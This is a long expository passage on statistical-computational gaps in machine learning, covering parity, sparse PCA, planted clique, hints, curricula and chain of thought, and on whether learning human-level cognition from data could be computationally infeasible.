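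Adding the intermediate term z₁z₂ to the four-way parity lowers the leap from 4 to 2 and the predicted number of steps from d³ to d. With a thousand inputs, ignoring constants, the number of steps falls from about a billion to about a thousand. Methods that fit weights to a fixed set of features need about d^D features or examples to learn a function of degree D, whether or not it contains easier terms.

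Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 300 neurons on a function with four terms. The terms involve the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 hidden inputs, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four stages separated by long plateaus, and the network learned the terms in the predicted order. The lengths of the plateaus were roughly what one would expect from the sizes of the leaps.

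The general conjecture remains unproved. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, when the layers are trained separately and the leaps grow as learning proceeds. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that other proofs of how hard parity is to learn also need special assumptions, such as noisy gradients averaged over the whole distribution. Reusing examples may reduce the data needed to about d^(L/2), but this is also unproved.

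## How more data, hints and intermediate steps close a gap

A staircase function is easier to learn than a parity of the same inputs because its labels also carry information about simpler parts of the rule. Difficulty therefore depends partly on what the learner is given. More data, a hint, the chance to ask questions, better-chosen examples or worked steps can each make an infeasible problem easy. Someone has to supply this help, and without it the learner often faces an astronomically long search.

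### Buying time with data

A learner can sometimes avoid a hard search by considering a larger family of rules. *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) illustrates this with an example from Pitt and Valiant. The rule answers yes if at least one of three lists has all its conditions met, where each condition concerns one of d yes-or-no inputs. About d/ε examples determine the rule up to an error rate of ε, but finding three lists that fit the examples is NP-hard.

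We can rewrite any such rule as a list of conditions of the form "a or b or c". Finding such a list is easy, because the learner can start with every possible condition and cross out those that some "yes" example violates. For d = 100, it starts with 8 million conditions. The larger family contains many more wrong rules, so the analysis of this method requires about d³/ε examples instead of d/ε. This analysis doesn't show that every fast method needs that many.

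To prove a real gap, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed a problem around a secret x of n bits. Each example contains a scrambled copy of x and a random string r, and its label is the parity of the bits of x that r selects. A learner with unlimited time can unscramble x, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on n. A fast learner can predict labels without finding x once it has about n examples, because nearly every new string is then an XOR of earlier ones, and its label is the XOR of their labels. If one-way permutations exist, no fast learner succeeds with about log n examples. Unlike earlier constructions, this one also allows data that no rule in the class fits perfectly.

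The proof uses the fact that a learner could make up such a small dataset by picking strings and guessing their labels. It would guess ten labels correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. With log₂ n examples the chance is one in n, so a fast learner that needed so few could break the scrambling function without any data.

The same reasoning limits how much a short hint can help. A learner that can check its answers can try all 2^b possible hints of b bits, so a hint of that length reduces the running time by a factor of at most about 2^b. If b is of order log n, this factor is a fixed power of n, which is not enough to reduce a superpolynomial running time to a polynomial one.

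Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, found a gap in a more natural problem. Each input has n entries. At most three are nonzero, and those are +1 or −1. Search queries are similar because each contains only a few of all possible words. A rule gives every entry a weight and answers yes if the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. The labels may be noisy, and the learner has to come within ε of the best rule's error rate.

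About n/ε² examples are enough in principle, and a fast algorithm succeeds with about n²/ε². For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, these are 100,000 and 100 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If inputs have at most two nonzero entries, a fast algorithm needs only slightly more than n/ε² examples, so the gap almost disappears.

The evidence for hardness comes from random logic formulas. Daniely and colleagues turn each clause of a formula into two examples, and each assignment of its variables into a set of weights. If some assignment satisfies unusually many clauses, some rule predicts the labels well. In a random formula with far more clauses than the learner has examples, the labels the learner hasn't seen are close to coin flips, and no learned rule predicts them. A fast learner could therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart. Feige conjectured in 2002 that this is infeasible.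 A stronger version of his conjecture rules out fast learning even with n^1.499/ε² examples. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are far too slow to contradict either version.

In the gap that Blanc and colleagues construct from a puzzle, an extra example works much like a hint. They prove that, up to polynomial factors, learning from s examples takes at least as long as solving the puzzle with s bits of advice.

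### A gradual trade in sparse PCA

In sparse PCA, every increase in data reduces the running time, even inside the hard region. Diagonal thresholding examines one variable at a time, and exhaustive search examines whole sets of k. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019), in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, connect the two with a family of algorithms that search over sets of ℓ variables and use the best set to identify the remaining active ones. With m samples and signal strength θ, the smallest ℓ that works is about k²/(θ²m). The running time is therefore about

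e^(k²/(θ²m)),

ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Doubling the number of samples halves the exponent, which reduces the running time to its square root.

Suppose 10,000 of a million variables are active and θ = 0.5. The formula gives about 10^174 steps with a million samples and about 10^87 with two million. Ordinary PCA reaches its sharp threshold at four million samples, and just above that the problem becomes easy. Collecting four times as much data may be expensive, but no computer could run 10^174 steps. Results on low-degree polynomials give evidence that this tradeoff between samples and steps is close to the best possible.

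*The Complexity of Sparse Tensor PCA* (Choo and d'Orsi, 2021) extends the trade between running time and signal strength to higher-order data. Its algorithms search over sets of t entries, and raising t by one multiplies the running time by about n. The signal strength required falls like 1/√t for a matrix and like 1/t for a three-dimensional array. According to Ding and colleagues, the running time for some other problems appears to jump from polynomial to nearly exponential at a single threshold, instead of changing gradually.

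Limiting the data can also create a gap in a problem that is otherwise easy. Mardia, Verchand and Wein (2024), in *Low-degree phase transitions for detecting a planted clique in sublinear time*, consider algorithms that may check only some pairs of vertices in a graph for links. Detecting a clique of k vertices in a graph of n vertices takes about n²/k² lookups with unlimited computation, but about n³/k³ with the best known fast test. For a clique of 10,000 in a graph with a million vertices, that is 10,000 lookups compared with a million, ignoring logarithms, out of 500 billion pairs. Mardia and colleagues prove that low-degree polynomials cannot do better than the fast test if all the lookups are chosen in advance.

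### Hints about the answer

A clique of 100 among a million vertices is far inside the hard region, but a list of 20 of its members makes the rest easy to find. An outsider is linked to all 20 with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million, so on average about one outsider is. The vertices linked to all 20 are therefore the other 80 members and perhaps one or two outsiders, which are easy to spot because each lacks links to about half of the remaining members. The search needs about 20 million lookups.

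A learner without the list would have to find 20 members itself. The odds that 20 vertices drawn at random all belong to the clique are about one in 10^81. Considering only sets that are cliques improves the odds, but the graph contains about 3 × 10^44 natural cliques of 20 vertices, compared with 5 × 10^20 inside the planted one.

Fewer names are enough if a better algorithm does the rest of the work, as in seed-set boosting.

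| Members named | Outsiders linked to all of them | Members still hidden | Odds of drawing such a set by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,600 | 94 | 1 in 10^24 |
| 10 | 980 | 90 | 1 in 10^40 |
| 20 | 1 | 80 | 1 in 10^81 |

With ten names, the hidden members form a clique whose size is nearly three times the square root of the number of remaining vertices, so the eigenvector method can find it. With six names, the ratio of clique size to that square root is 0.75, above the 0.61 that message passing needs in large graphs.

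The list of known members has to grow with n. A fixed number can't close the gap, because an algorithm without the hint could try every set of that size in polynomial time. Mardia (2021), in *Logspace Reducibility From Secret Leakage Planted Clique*, uses this reasoning to support the assumption that the problem stays hard when a few members are known. Knowing about log₂ n members is enough to rule out nearly all outsiders.

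The list may also contain mistakes. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (2015) gives an algorithm that starts from a shortlist in which only a fixed fraction of the vertices are members. The algorithm samples a few vertices from the shortlist and tries every subset of the necessary size. If half the shortlist is correct, a sample of 40 contains about 20 members, and there are about 140 billion subsets of 20 to try. That computation is large but feasible, and in general the number of subsets is at most a fixed power of n.

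What a hint reveals can matter more than how many bits it contains. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* describes a version of planted clique in which the vertices are divided into labelled groups and each group contains exactly one clique member. For a clique of 100 among a million vertices, knowing this reduces the number of possible cliques from about 10^442 to 10^400, so the hint provides about 140 bits. Researchers still believe the problem is hard when the clique is smaller than √n, which is 1,000 here. Learning the identities of six clique members provides only about 80 bits, but it makes the rest of the clique easy to find.

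The paper tests whether a hint is harmless by comparing two random cliques that are both consistent with it. If they rarely share many vertices, the problem should stay hard. With labelled groups as the hint, two such cliques share 0.01 vertices on average, the same as with no hint. If the hint names six members, they always share at least six. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) notes that low-degree polynomials and statistical queries still need cliques of about √n vertices when the leak is small enough. Cryptographers have proved that the learning with errors problem stays hard after some leaks about the secret, but nobody has a comparable proof for planted clique.

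### Asking questions

Parity becomes easy to learn with membership queries, in which the learner chooses its own inputs and asks for their labels. It asks for the label of any input, then flips one bit and asks again. If the label changes, the rule depends on that bit. Testing each of 1,000 bits this way, always from the same starting input, takes 1,001 queries and identifies the whole rule, whether it depends on 20 bits or 500.

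Noise only moderately increases the number of questions needed. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and asking the same question again gives the same answer. The learner can instead test each bit on many different random inputs. A single comparison is misleading 18% of the time, but a majority vote over 45 comparisons is almost always right. For 1,000 bits, this takes 90,000 questions and finds all the relevant bits with a probability above 99%. The Goldreich–Levin theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use in their proof, shows that the secret can be recovered in polynomial time even if the answers are right only slightly more than half the time.

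The helper must be able to label any input, including inputs that would never occur naturally, but doesn't need to know which bits matter. A learner with only random examples could wait for two inputs that differ in a single bit, but the chance that a given pair of 1,000-bit inputs does so is about one in 10^298.

Some rules remain infeasible to learn even when the learner can choose inputs and see the outputs. Pseudorandom functions are an example, because their definition already allows an attacker to do this.

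### Choosing the training examples

Parity also becomes easier to learn if most input bits have the same value. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and suppose that 20 of 100 bits are relevant and each bit is −1 with probability 1/40. The label is −1 when an odd number of relevant bits are −1. Exactly one relevant bit is −1 in 96% of the examples labelled −1, so a simple count over these examples shows that relevant bits are −1 more often than irrelevant ones.

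An ordinary network trained only on biased examples can reach zero error on them and still make many mistakes on balanced inputs, which look very different. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, therefore train first on biased examples and then on balanced ones. The network identifies the relevant bits in the first stage and learns to compute their parity in the second.

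Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a two-layer network trained with a curriculum learns any parity of an even number k of relevant bits among d. The number of computations is a power of d whose exponent does not depend on k. Without a curriculum, gradient methods of limited precision need a number of computations whose exponent is proportional to k. The proof assumes that the layers are trained separately and with particular error measures. They also confirmed the benefit in experiments, including one with 20 relevant bits among 100, which gives 5 × 10^20 candidate rules.

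The curriculum's designer does not need to know which bits are relevant, because the same bias works for all of them. But someone must be able to label biased inputs correctly. A learner could not pick these inputs out of ordinary data, because an input with at most five −1s appears only about once in 10^22 balanced examples. Cornacchia and Mossel name this as a limitation, because in practice the dataset is usually fixed.

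The early stages of a curriculum can also leave out inputs the learner needs. Cornacchia and Mossel define a function that equals one parity when an input has few +1s and a different parity when it has many. If the early stages include only inputs with few +1s, the learner gets no information about the second parity from them. For any fixed number of stages, the curriculum fails on some function of this type. They conjecture that changing the proportion of +1s continuously, rather than in stages, would help.

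*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes of rules can be learned quickly from a suitable training distribution, but not when training and test data come from the same distribution. Statisticians normally want training data to resemble the data on which they will use the rule. Earlier work had found such cases for particular learning methods, whereas this result holds even when the learner can adapt to each training distribution.

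### Showing the steps

Worked steps divide a hard parity problem into easy ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bits are relevant, and each example lists the results of 19 products, the last of which is the label. Each product combines two values, which may be original bits or earlier products. For each step, the learner only has to find which two values were combined, out of at most about 518,000 possible pairs. Finding the whole rule therefore takes about 10 million checks, whereas without the intermediate products the learner has about 3 × 10^41 candidate rules.

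The intermediate steps also make the signal large enough for gradient descent to use. The typical signal is about 1/700 for a pair of bits, which a few million examples can reveal, compared with about 1/(6 × 10^20) for the full parity.

Wies and colleagues proved in 2023 that recurrent networks can learn parity from such steps. Their result extends to other tasks that split into a polynomial number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Kim and Suzuki studied a one-layer Transformer that writes out its intermediate results, known as chain of thought. They proved that gradient training without these steps is infeasible when a fixed fraction of the bits is relevant. This lower bound applies to models that process each example separately and learn from averaged gradients, so it does not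 cover Gaussian elimination.

With intermediate steps in the training data, a single gradient update is enough to learn the computation, provided that training supplies the correct earlier results at each step. If the model has to build on its own earlier results, it needs extra data to check them. In both cases, someone who can already carry out the computation has to write down the steps.

Errors in the steps can undo the benefit. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) analyses Kim and Suzuki's training method and finds that it works only if the fraction of corrupted examples is at most of order 1/k, where k is the number of relevant bits. Biased inputs and intermediate steps can also interfere with each other. A one-layer Transformer can learn a biased version of parity in one update without any steps, but biased inputs make Kim and Suzuki's method worse.

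The steps also have to follow a consistent method. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies examples whose steps come from two people who reason differently, where an unknown rule determines who handles each input. If certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, some tasks remain infeasible to learn from these mixed examples.

A mixture of answer lengths can help. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a curriculum whose stages have answers of different lengths. In its experiments, networks learned to imitate semiautomata, which are simple machines that update an internal state with each input symbol. Training on all the stages at once also worked when the examples included hints about the length of the answer.

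Rewarding only the final answer makes parity hard to learn again. Suppose a learner writes its own intermediate steps and earns a reward when the final label is correct. A partly correct set of bits earns no more reward than a completely wrong one, so the reward cannot guide the learner until it happens to guess the correct set, which almost never happens at random.

Learning from rewards is easier if the learner already has some of the skill. If it gets each of 20 independent steps right 80% of the time, about one attempt in 87 is entirely correct, and rewards can strengthen it. At 10% per step, the odds fall to one in 10^20. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* proposes a method for learners that start with less skill. The method shows the learner the first part of a worked solution and rewards it for finishing correctly, so at first the learner has to find only the last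 few steps. It then shows less of the solution as the learner improves. Someone still has to supply complete solutions for training.

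## What it would take for human-level cognition to lie behind a gap

Learning to think as people do could resemble learning a noisy parity. The text, images and other records that people produce might determine a program with human-level ability, while no feasible learner could find that program. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The available data determine a program with human-level ability.
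2. Finding such a program from those data is a problem in the hard region.
3. No side information available to the learner moves the problem out of the hard region.
4. A feasible learner therefore fails, however much data of that kind it has.

This version is a reconstruction. The closest argument in print is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from examples, but they do not compare what the data determine with what a fast learner can extract. An online essay, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, argues more loosely that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn, but such limits could make learning slow without making it infeasible.

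The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. In many problems, including sparse PCA, a fast learner can pass the computational threshold with enough data of the same kind. A learner would fail "however much data" it has only if it faced a problem like noisy sparse parity, where extra examples are not expected to help, or if the computational threshold were beyond all the data anyone could collect. The hard region also depends on the best algorithms known today, so the conclusion assumes that nobody will find a better one.

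### Structure that leaves no trace

The argument is most plausible if good behaviour depends on hidden structure that barely affects simple statistics. Suppose an experienced doctor's decision depends on 20 of 1,000 facts about a patient, and changing any one of the 20 reverses it. If the facts vary independently and each is as likely to be true as false, no single fact or combination of 19 correlates with the decision. About 260 recorded decisions would contain enough information to determine the rule, even if one in ten were mistaken, but a learner would still have 3 × 10^41 candidate rules to search.

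Such a learner could do well at everything else. Suppose one in every 10,000 words of a text depends on a rule like this. Missing the rule would raise the average prediction error by only about 0.00005 bits per word. As training continued, the error would level off, as it does when only real randomness remains.

We don't expect any fast test of the data to distinguish these two cases, because we could use a test that detected the structure to recover it. We could replace one of the 1,000 facts with coin flips in every example and run the test again. If the test no longer found structure, that fact must be relevant. Repeating this for each fact would reveal the whole rule, and finding the rule is believed to be infeasible when the labels are noisy. We would notice the learner's failure only if someone with the doctor's skill checked its answers to the right cases.

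All of this requires every smaller combination of facts to be uninformative. If one relevant fact agreed with the decision even 51% of the time, it would stand out among the 1,000 facts after about 40,000 examples. The learner could then look for combinations that include it, as networks do with staircase functions. Nobody has shown that any important human skill is as well hidden as a parity.

### Whether the data determine the ability

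A finite amount of data is enough to determine a finite program's behaviour on typical inputs. By the counting argument for learning from examples, about 0.7·K/ε random examples are enough to learn a K-bit program with yes-or-no outputs to an error rate of ε. For a one-gigabyte program and an error rate of 1%, that is about 550 billion examples. Nobody knows how short a program with human-level ability could be, so this figure only illustrates the scale.

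The counting argument guarantees good performance only on new examples of the same kind. Human-level ability includes coping with unfamiliar situations, and two programs could agree on nearly everything in the record but behave differently in an emergency it never covers. In that case, the data would not determine the ability, and learning it from them would be impossible with any amount of computation, though different data might help. A learner's failure is therefore evidence of a gap only if there is reason to think that its data were sufficient.

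Van Rooij and colleagues generously assume that their imaginary engineer has perfect data, without errors or sampling bias. They also assume that a suitable program exists, since on their view human cognition is itself a computation. But even if the program exists, the data may not be enough to identify it.

### A distribution for cognition

A gap theorem concerns a specified probability distribution. For planted clique, one sentence is enough to describe how to generate the graph and where to hide the clique. A gap theorem for cognition would need a rule for drawing a mind at random, along with the situations it meets and its responses, and nobody has specified one.

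The hidden structure has to be random for the theorem to be meaningful. As Wein points out, if the clique were always in the same place, a trivial algorithm could simply output that location. Human cognition is also a fixed target. If a program with human-level ability exists, so does a fast algorithm that ignores the data and prints that program. We do not know what this algorithm is, but a theorem stating that no fast algorithm exists would be false.

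A researcher could avoid this by treating the human mind as one draw from a distribution of possible minds. But the theorem would then be about typical draws, and the human mind might be unusually easy to learn, for instance because skills that are hard to pick up from other people tend to die out.

Another approach would be to prove hardness for a simplified model of cognition. Wein argues that if even an idealised version of a problem is hard, the real problem probably is too. This argument holds only if the idealisation makes the problem easier. Removing the simple terms from a staircase function, for example, shortens the formula but makes the function much harder to learn. A simplified model of cognition could likewise be hard to learn because the simplification removed regularities that a learner would have used.

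The best-known claim that human-like AI cannot be learned from data rests on a worst-case proof. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who samples situations together with human responses, and who wants a program of at most K bits that responds acceptably slightly more often than chance. They prove that a fast method for this task would solve an NP-hard problem: telling whether some small, fast program predicts a set of labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The proof requires the method to work for every distribution that a fast procedure can generate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. The same proof would show that nobody can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection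 on which neural networks succeeded in 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. This objection is decisive against the proof, though Guerzhoy does not claim that human-level ability is learnable. A gap argument would concern typical draws from a stated distribution, and would compare the data needed with and without a limit on computation. If that distribution resembled human behaviour, the argument would avoid Guerzhoy's objection. But it would rest on less secure assumptions, because it would need conjectures about average-case hardness, whereas the NP-hardness proof needs only the widely held belief that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms. Nobody yet has the mathematical description of human behaviour that a gap argument would need.

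### Brains have a fixed size

Gap theorems describe what happens as a problem grows, but a brain has a fixed size, and so does the record of human behaviour at any given time. Van Rooij and colleagues let n be the length of a description of the situation, which can grow without limit in the mathematics but not in a person's life. If we fix the program's size at one gigabyte, trying every possible program takes about 2^(8 billion) runs. That number is a constant, so the search formally counts as polynomial in the amount of data, although no computer could carry it out.

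Growth rates can therefore mislead in both directions. The algorithms that disproved the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 improved the known growth rate for 3-SAT without speeding up any computation of realistic size. A barrier can also be real in practice even if a polynomial-time algorithm exists. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) suggests that the difference between quadratic or cubic time and higher powers may matter in machine learning. With 10^13 items of data, quadratic time is about 10^26 steps and cubic time about 10^39.

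A version of the argument for a fixed size would need specific numbers. One example could be the claim that no learner with a description of at most a million characters can find a program with human-level ability from 10^15 bytes of records in 10^30 operations. The limit on the description prevents the learner from having the answer built in. Nobody knows how to prove statements of this kind, but cryptographers rely on similar ones when they choose the length of a key based on how much computation the best known attack requires.

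The argument can still hold for a brain of fixed size, but whether it does depends on the actual numbers. Exhaustive search can easily find a parity with 5 relevant bits among 100, but not one with 20 among 1,000. A theorem about growing n would not establish which of the two human cognition resembles more.

### Many programs may be good enough

Many different programs could have human-level ability, whereas a planted clique is a single hidden object. People differ in how they reason and still reach similar results. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that many algorithms might differ from human cognition and still behave in a sufficiently human-like way.

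Finding any one of many solutions can be much easier than finding a particular one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a planted clique of order n^0.33 in a random graph, which means about 100 vertices when the graph has a million. But the greedy method almost immediately finds a clique of about 20 vertices in the million-vertex graph, because there are about 3 × 10^44 of them. A learner that needs any capable program, rather than a particular one, may have a similarly easier task.

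Having many solutions does not guarantee that one is easy to find. The same graph has about 4 × 10^16 cliques of 30 vertices, yet no known polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques 50% larger than those the greedy method finds. If capable programs are like these cliques, cognition could still be hard to learn. The evidence would then have to come from the theory of optimisation without a planted solution, such as overlap-gap arguments, and not from theorems about recovering a planted one.

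The learner can also choose the form of its program. An equivalent program in a larger family may be much easier to find, as with the rule made of three lists of conditions. Even if reconstructing how the brain computes something were infeasible, it might be feasible to find another program that produces the same behaviour.

### Partial success

A learner that has found 19 of the 20 relevant bits of a parity still predicts no better than chance. With most human abilities, partial progress already improves performance. Someone who knows half the words of a language can hold a simple conversation, and a chess player who looks two moves ahead usually beats one who looks only one ahead.

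Partial success is valuable in itself and also guides the search. If each relevant bit improved the predictions independently of the others, a learner could find all 20 by testing one bit at a time, which would take about 1,000 tests instead of 3 × 10^41. Gradual improvement in an ability is therefore some evidence that at least the early stages are not in a hard region.

Early progress does not show that the later stages are easy. Suppose that a function of 1,000 inputs has several simple terms, followed by one that involves ten new inputs at once. If the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues is right, an ordinary network would learn the simple terms quickly and then need about 1,000^9, or 10^27, steps to learn the last one. Its performance would rise steadily and then stay on a plateau for longer than anyone could wait. A defender of the gap argument could accept all the progress up to the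 plateau and claim only that the rest is out of reach.

### Help that the record already contains

Human records contain a lot of side information. Textbooks arrange exercises by difficulty, proofs and worked solutions show intermediate steps, and teachers' corrections identify mistakes. The premise that no side information helps would have to be true despite this.

Relatedly, Guerzhoy points out that people have limited working memory, so they often write down intermediate results during long calculations. If the data include these notes, the task may become much easier to learn. If someone removes the notes to make the task hard, that difficulty is weak evidence about learning from real human records. Many of the complicated procedures people follow also exist as computer code, and a learner that has the code does not need to infer the procedure from its outputs.

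A short hint can be enough if it contains the right information. Identifying 20 relevant bits among 1,000 takes about 138 bits of information, which a sentence listing them would provide. But someone has to know which bits are relevant, and people often can't explain their own skills. For example, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

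Even a speaker who cannot explain the rules of their language can judge new sentences. In the parity problem, a learner who chooses the questions can work out the rule from correct answers, even if the person answering does not know it. For the premise to hold, people would have to be unable to explain the skill and also unable to answer the questions that would reveal it. This is more plausible for judgements that depend on real circumstances or take years to prove right or wrong than for judgements about sentences.

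Assumptions built into a learner's design, called inductive biases, can also make it feasible to solve a problem that blind search could not. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image and are particularly easy to train on natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find suitable inductive biases for human-level AI, but knows of no proof that finding them is impossible.

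A learner may not need human records. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. A gap in learning from one kind of data would not rule out learning the same ability another way.

### Whole minds and single abilities

The argument can be about human-level cognition as a whole or only about particular abilities. The narrower claim is easier to state precisely. A researcher could choose one skill, specify a distribution of tasks that require it, and measure how well people perform on them. The researcher could then estimate how much data is enough to determine the skill and look for evidence that fast methods need more.

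A gap for one ability would create a gap for human-level cognition only if no system could reach human level without that ability. A system might do the same work in another way, as a calculator multiplies without imitating human mental arithmetic. Many of the objections to the claim that human-level cognition lies behind a gap therefore also apply to the step from a single ability to human-level cognition.

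Van Rooij and colleagues extend their claim to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, arguing that each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They add that dividing the mind into parts would not help, because if fast methods could model every part and join the parts together, they could also model the whole, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, this argument would show only that modelling at least one part, or joining the parts, is hard. It would not show that any particular ability is hard to model.

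Some human behaviour is certainly infeasible to predict, but this can be true for uninteresting reasons. Guerzhoy's example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, even a learner with unlimited computation could not predict the encrypted text, so this is not a gap. If the person instead used a modern cipher with a short key for many messages, enough pairs of original and encrypted texts would determine the key, but no known feasible learner could find it. This has the form of a gap, but other people could not predict the encrypted text either, so failing to predict it does not put a learner below human level. People can encrypt with a known key, and a learner can acquire that ability from a description of the cipher.

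Predicting a text can also require more ability than writing it. Finzi and colleagues mention texts that contain two prime numbers and their product. The writer can choose the primes and multiply them. If the text gives the product first, a learner has to factor it to predict the primes, which is believed to be infeasible for large numbers. A remaining error in predicting human text may therefore reflect problems that the writers could not have solved.

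### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that helps to state the question more exactly. They start from the idea that a good explanation of data gives a short total description. This description has two parts, a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the extra bits needed to specify the actual data using those probabilities. For data X and a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

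|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, E is the average over the data distribution, and only programs that run within time T are allowed. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures their structure. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random.

Pseudorandom numbers show why the time limit matters. Suppose a secure generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output by giving the generator and the seed, which takes little more than 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer, such output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. The theorem is about the limit as the seed grows, but in practice, too, nobody can compress the output of a good generator without the seed.

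Noisy parity raises a complication that matters for cognition. Suppose there are a million labelled examples in which 20 of 1,000 bits are relevant and 10% of the labels are wrong. The table gives the description of the labels when the inputs are known, excluding a short fixed program. It assumes noisy sparse parity is as hard as researchers believe.

| Rule and permitted programs | Structure | Apparent randomness |
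|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule, any fast program | 138 bits | 469,000 bits |
| One fixed rule, only programs that feasible training can find | Almost none | 1,000,000 bits |
| Rule drawn at random for each dataset, any fast program | Almost none | 1,000,000 bits |

Epiplexity limits how long the program may run, but not how long it takes to find the program. A program that contains the 20 relevant positions is short and fast, so the rule counts as visible structure even if no learner could discover it. The same difficulty arises with a clique in a fixed place. If the rule is drawn afresh for each dataset, the program cannot contain it in advance and has to work it out within the time limit.

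Since human cognition is a fixed target, the definition needs a further restriction. In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues mention allowing only models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network design. The gap argument then becomes a comparison between two programs for the same data, the best one that runs fast enough and the best one that any feasible training procedure can find. The full claim is that the first program has human-level ability, the second does not, and more data of the same kind would not change this. A partial claim makes the same comparison for a single skill.

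The difference between the two programs could be small in bits and still matter greatly. In the parity example, 138 bits separate knowing the rule from guessing. A model of human text might contain gigabytes of structure about vocabulary and facts but lack a few hundred bits that an important skill depends on. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not whether it is useful for a given task.

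Experiments can estimate only the second program. Searching all fast programs is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how training progresses. Their simpler method uses the area between the curve of prediction errors and its final level. If the error falls slowly over a long period, the network is learning a lot of structure. If it never falls, the estimate is close to zero, whether the data are random or contain structure the network missed.

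One of their experiments shows that this can happen with very simple structure. It used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict it after 48 steps. They quickly learned one rule, called rule 15, and kept improving on rule 54 as they were given more computation. They made no progress on rule 30, so its estimated entropy was maximal and its estimated epiplexity was zero.

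But a short program can predict the result for rule 30 exactly, with 3,072 cell updates per example. There are only 256 rules of this type, and a computer could try them all on a few examples in well under a second. The flat error curve therefore reflects a limit of these networks or their training, not evidence that the problem is computationally hard. In another experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, networks reached the best possible predictions, except when they had to work backwards from the result to the starting row.

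A plateau can also depend on how much computation the learner has. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the moves before the final position or after it. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but the networks also extracted more structure from them. With little computation, the two versions gave the same results, probably because the networks had learned only surface patterns common to both. The networks learned the deeper structure only with more computation, so a plateau at one level of computation is weak evidence that the remaining structure is infeasible to learn.

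## What brains, evolution and trained models say about such a gap

Children acquire human-level cognition from limited experience, with brains of limited speed. A feasible learner therefore exists, at least one that starts with a human brain. A learner that starts blank could still face a hard region, because evolution may have given the brain side information that makes the task easy.

### What a child hears and computes

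Children hear a few million words a year, though the number varies widely between homes. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an approximate upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses 2 to 7 million a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives more than 42 million between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours of exposure a day.

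*Growing Up in a Digital World* reports between 4,228 and 34,418 adult words a day in recordings from the homes of 84 two-year-olds, with a mean of 17,267. If those rates held until age 18, the total would be roughly 30 to 230 million spoken words. Reading adds to this. *How Many Words Do We Know?* compares people who get all their language from conversation, television or constant reading, and finds major differences in how many words they encounter.

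Even 230 million words is far fewer than the trillions on which developers train language models. But a child also sees and handles things, and takes part in conversations. The two-year-olds in the home recordings averaged 829 conversational turns a day, or about 300,000 a year. According to *What exactly is Universal Grammar*, studies of hearing children with deaf parents show that mere exposure to a language is not enough to learn it. A child can also say something and see how people react, which resembles the membership queries that make parity easy to learn.

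The brain's computation is harder to estimate than its input. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match what the brain does. Over 18 years, that is about 6 × 10^23 operations. Copying the brain's workings in detail would take far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10^18 operations per second for a network of spiking neurons to 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cells' chemistry. Over 18 years, those rates give about 6 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^33 operations.

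All of these totals are too small for a large blind search. Finding 20 relevant facts among 1,000 from noisy examples means choosing from about 3 × 10^41 candidate rules, which is 50 million times the largest total. So either the skills people learn in childhood contain no structure hidden this well, or the brain starts with information about where to look.

### A child's data without a child's brain

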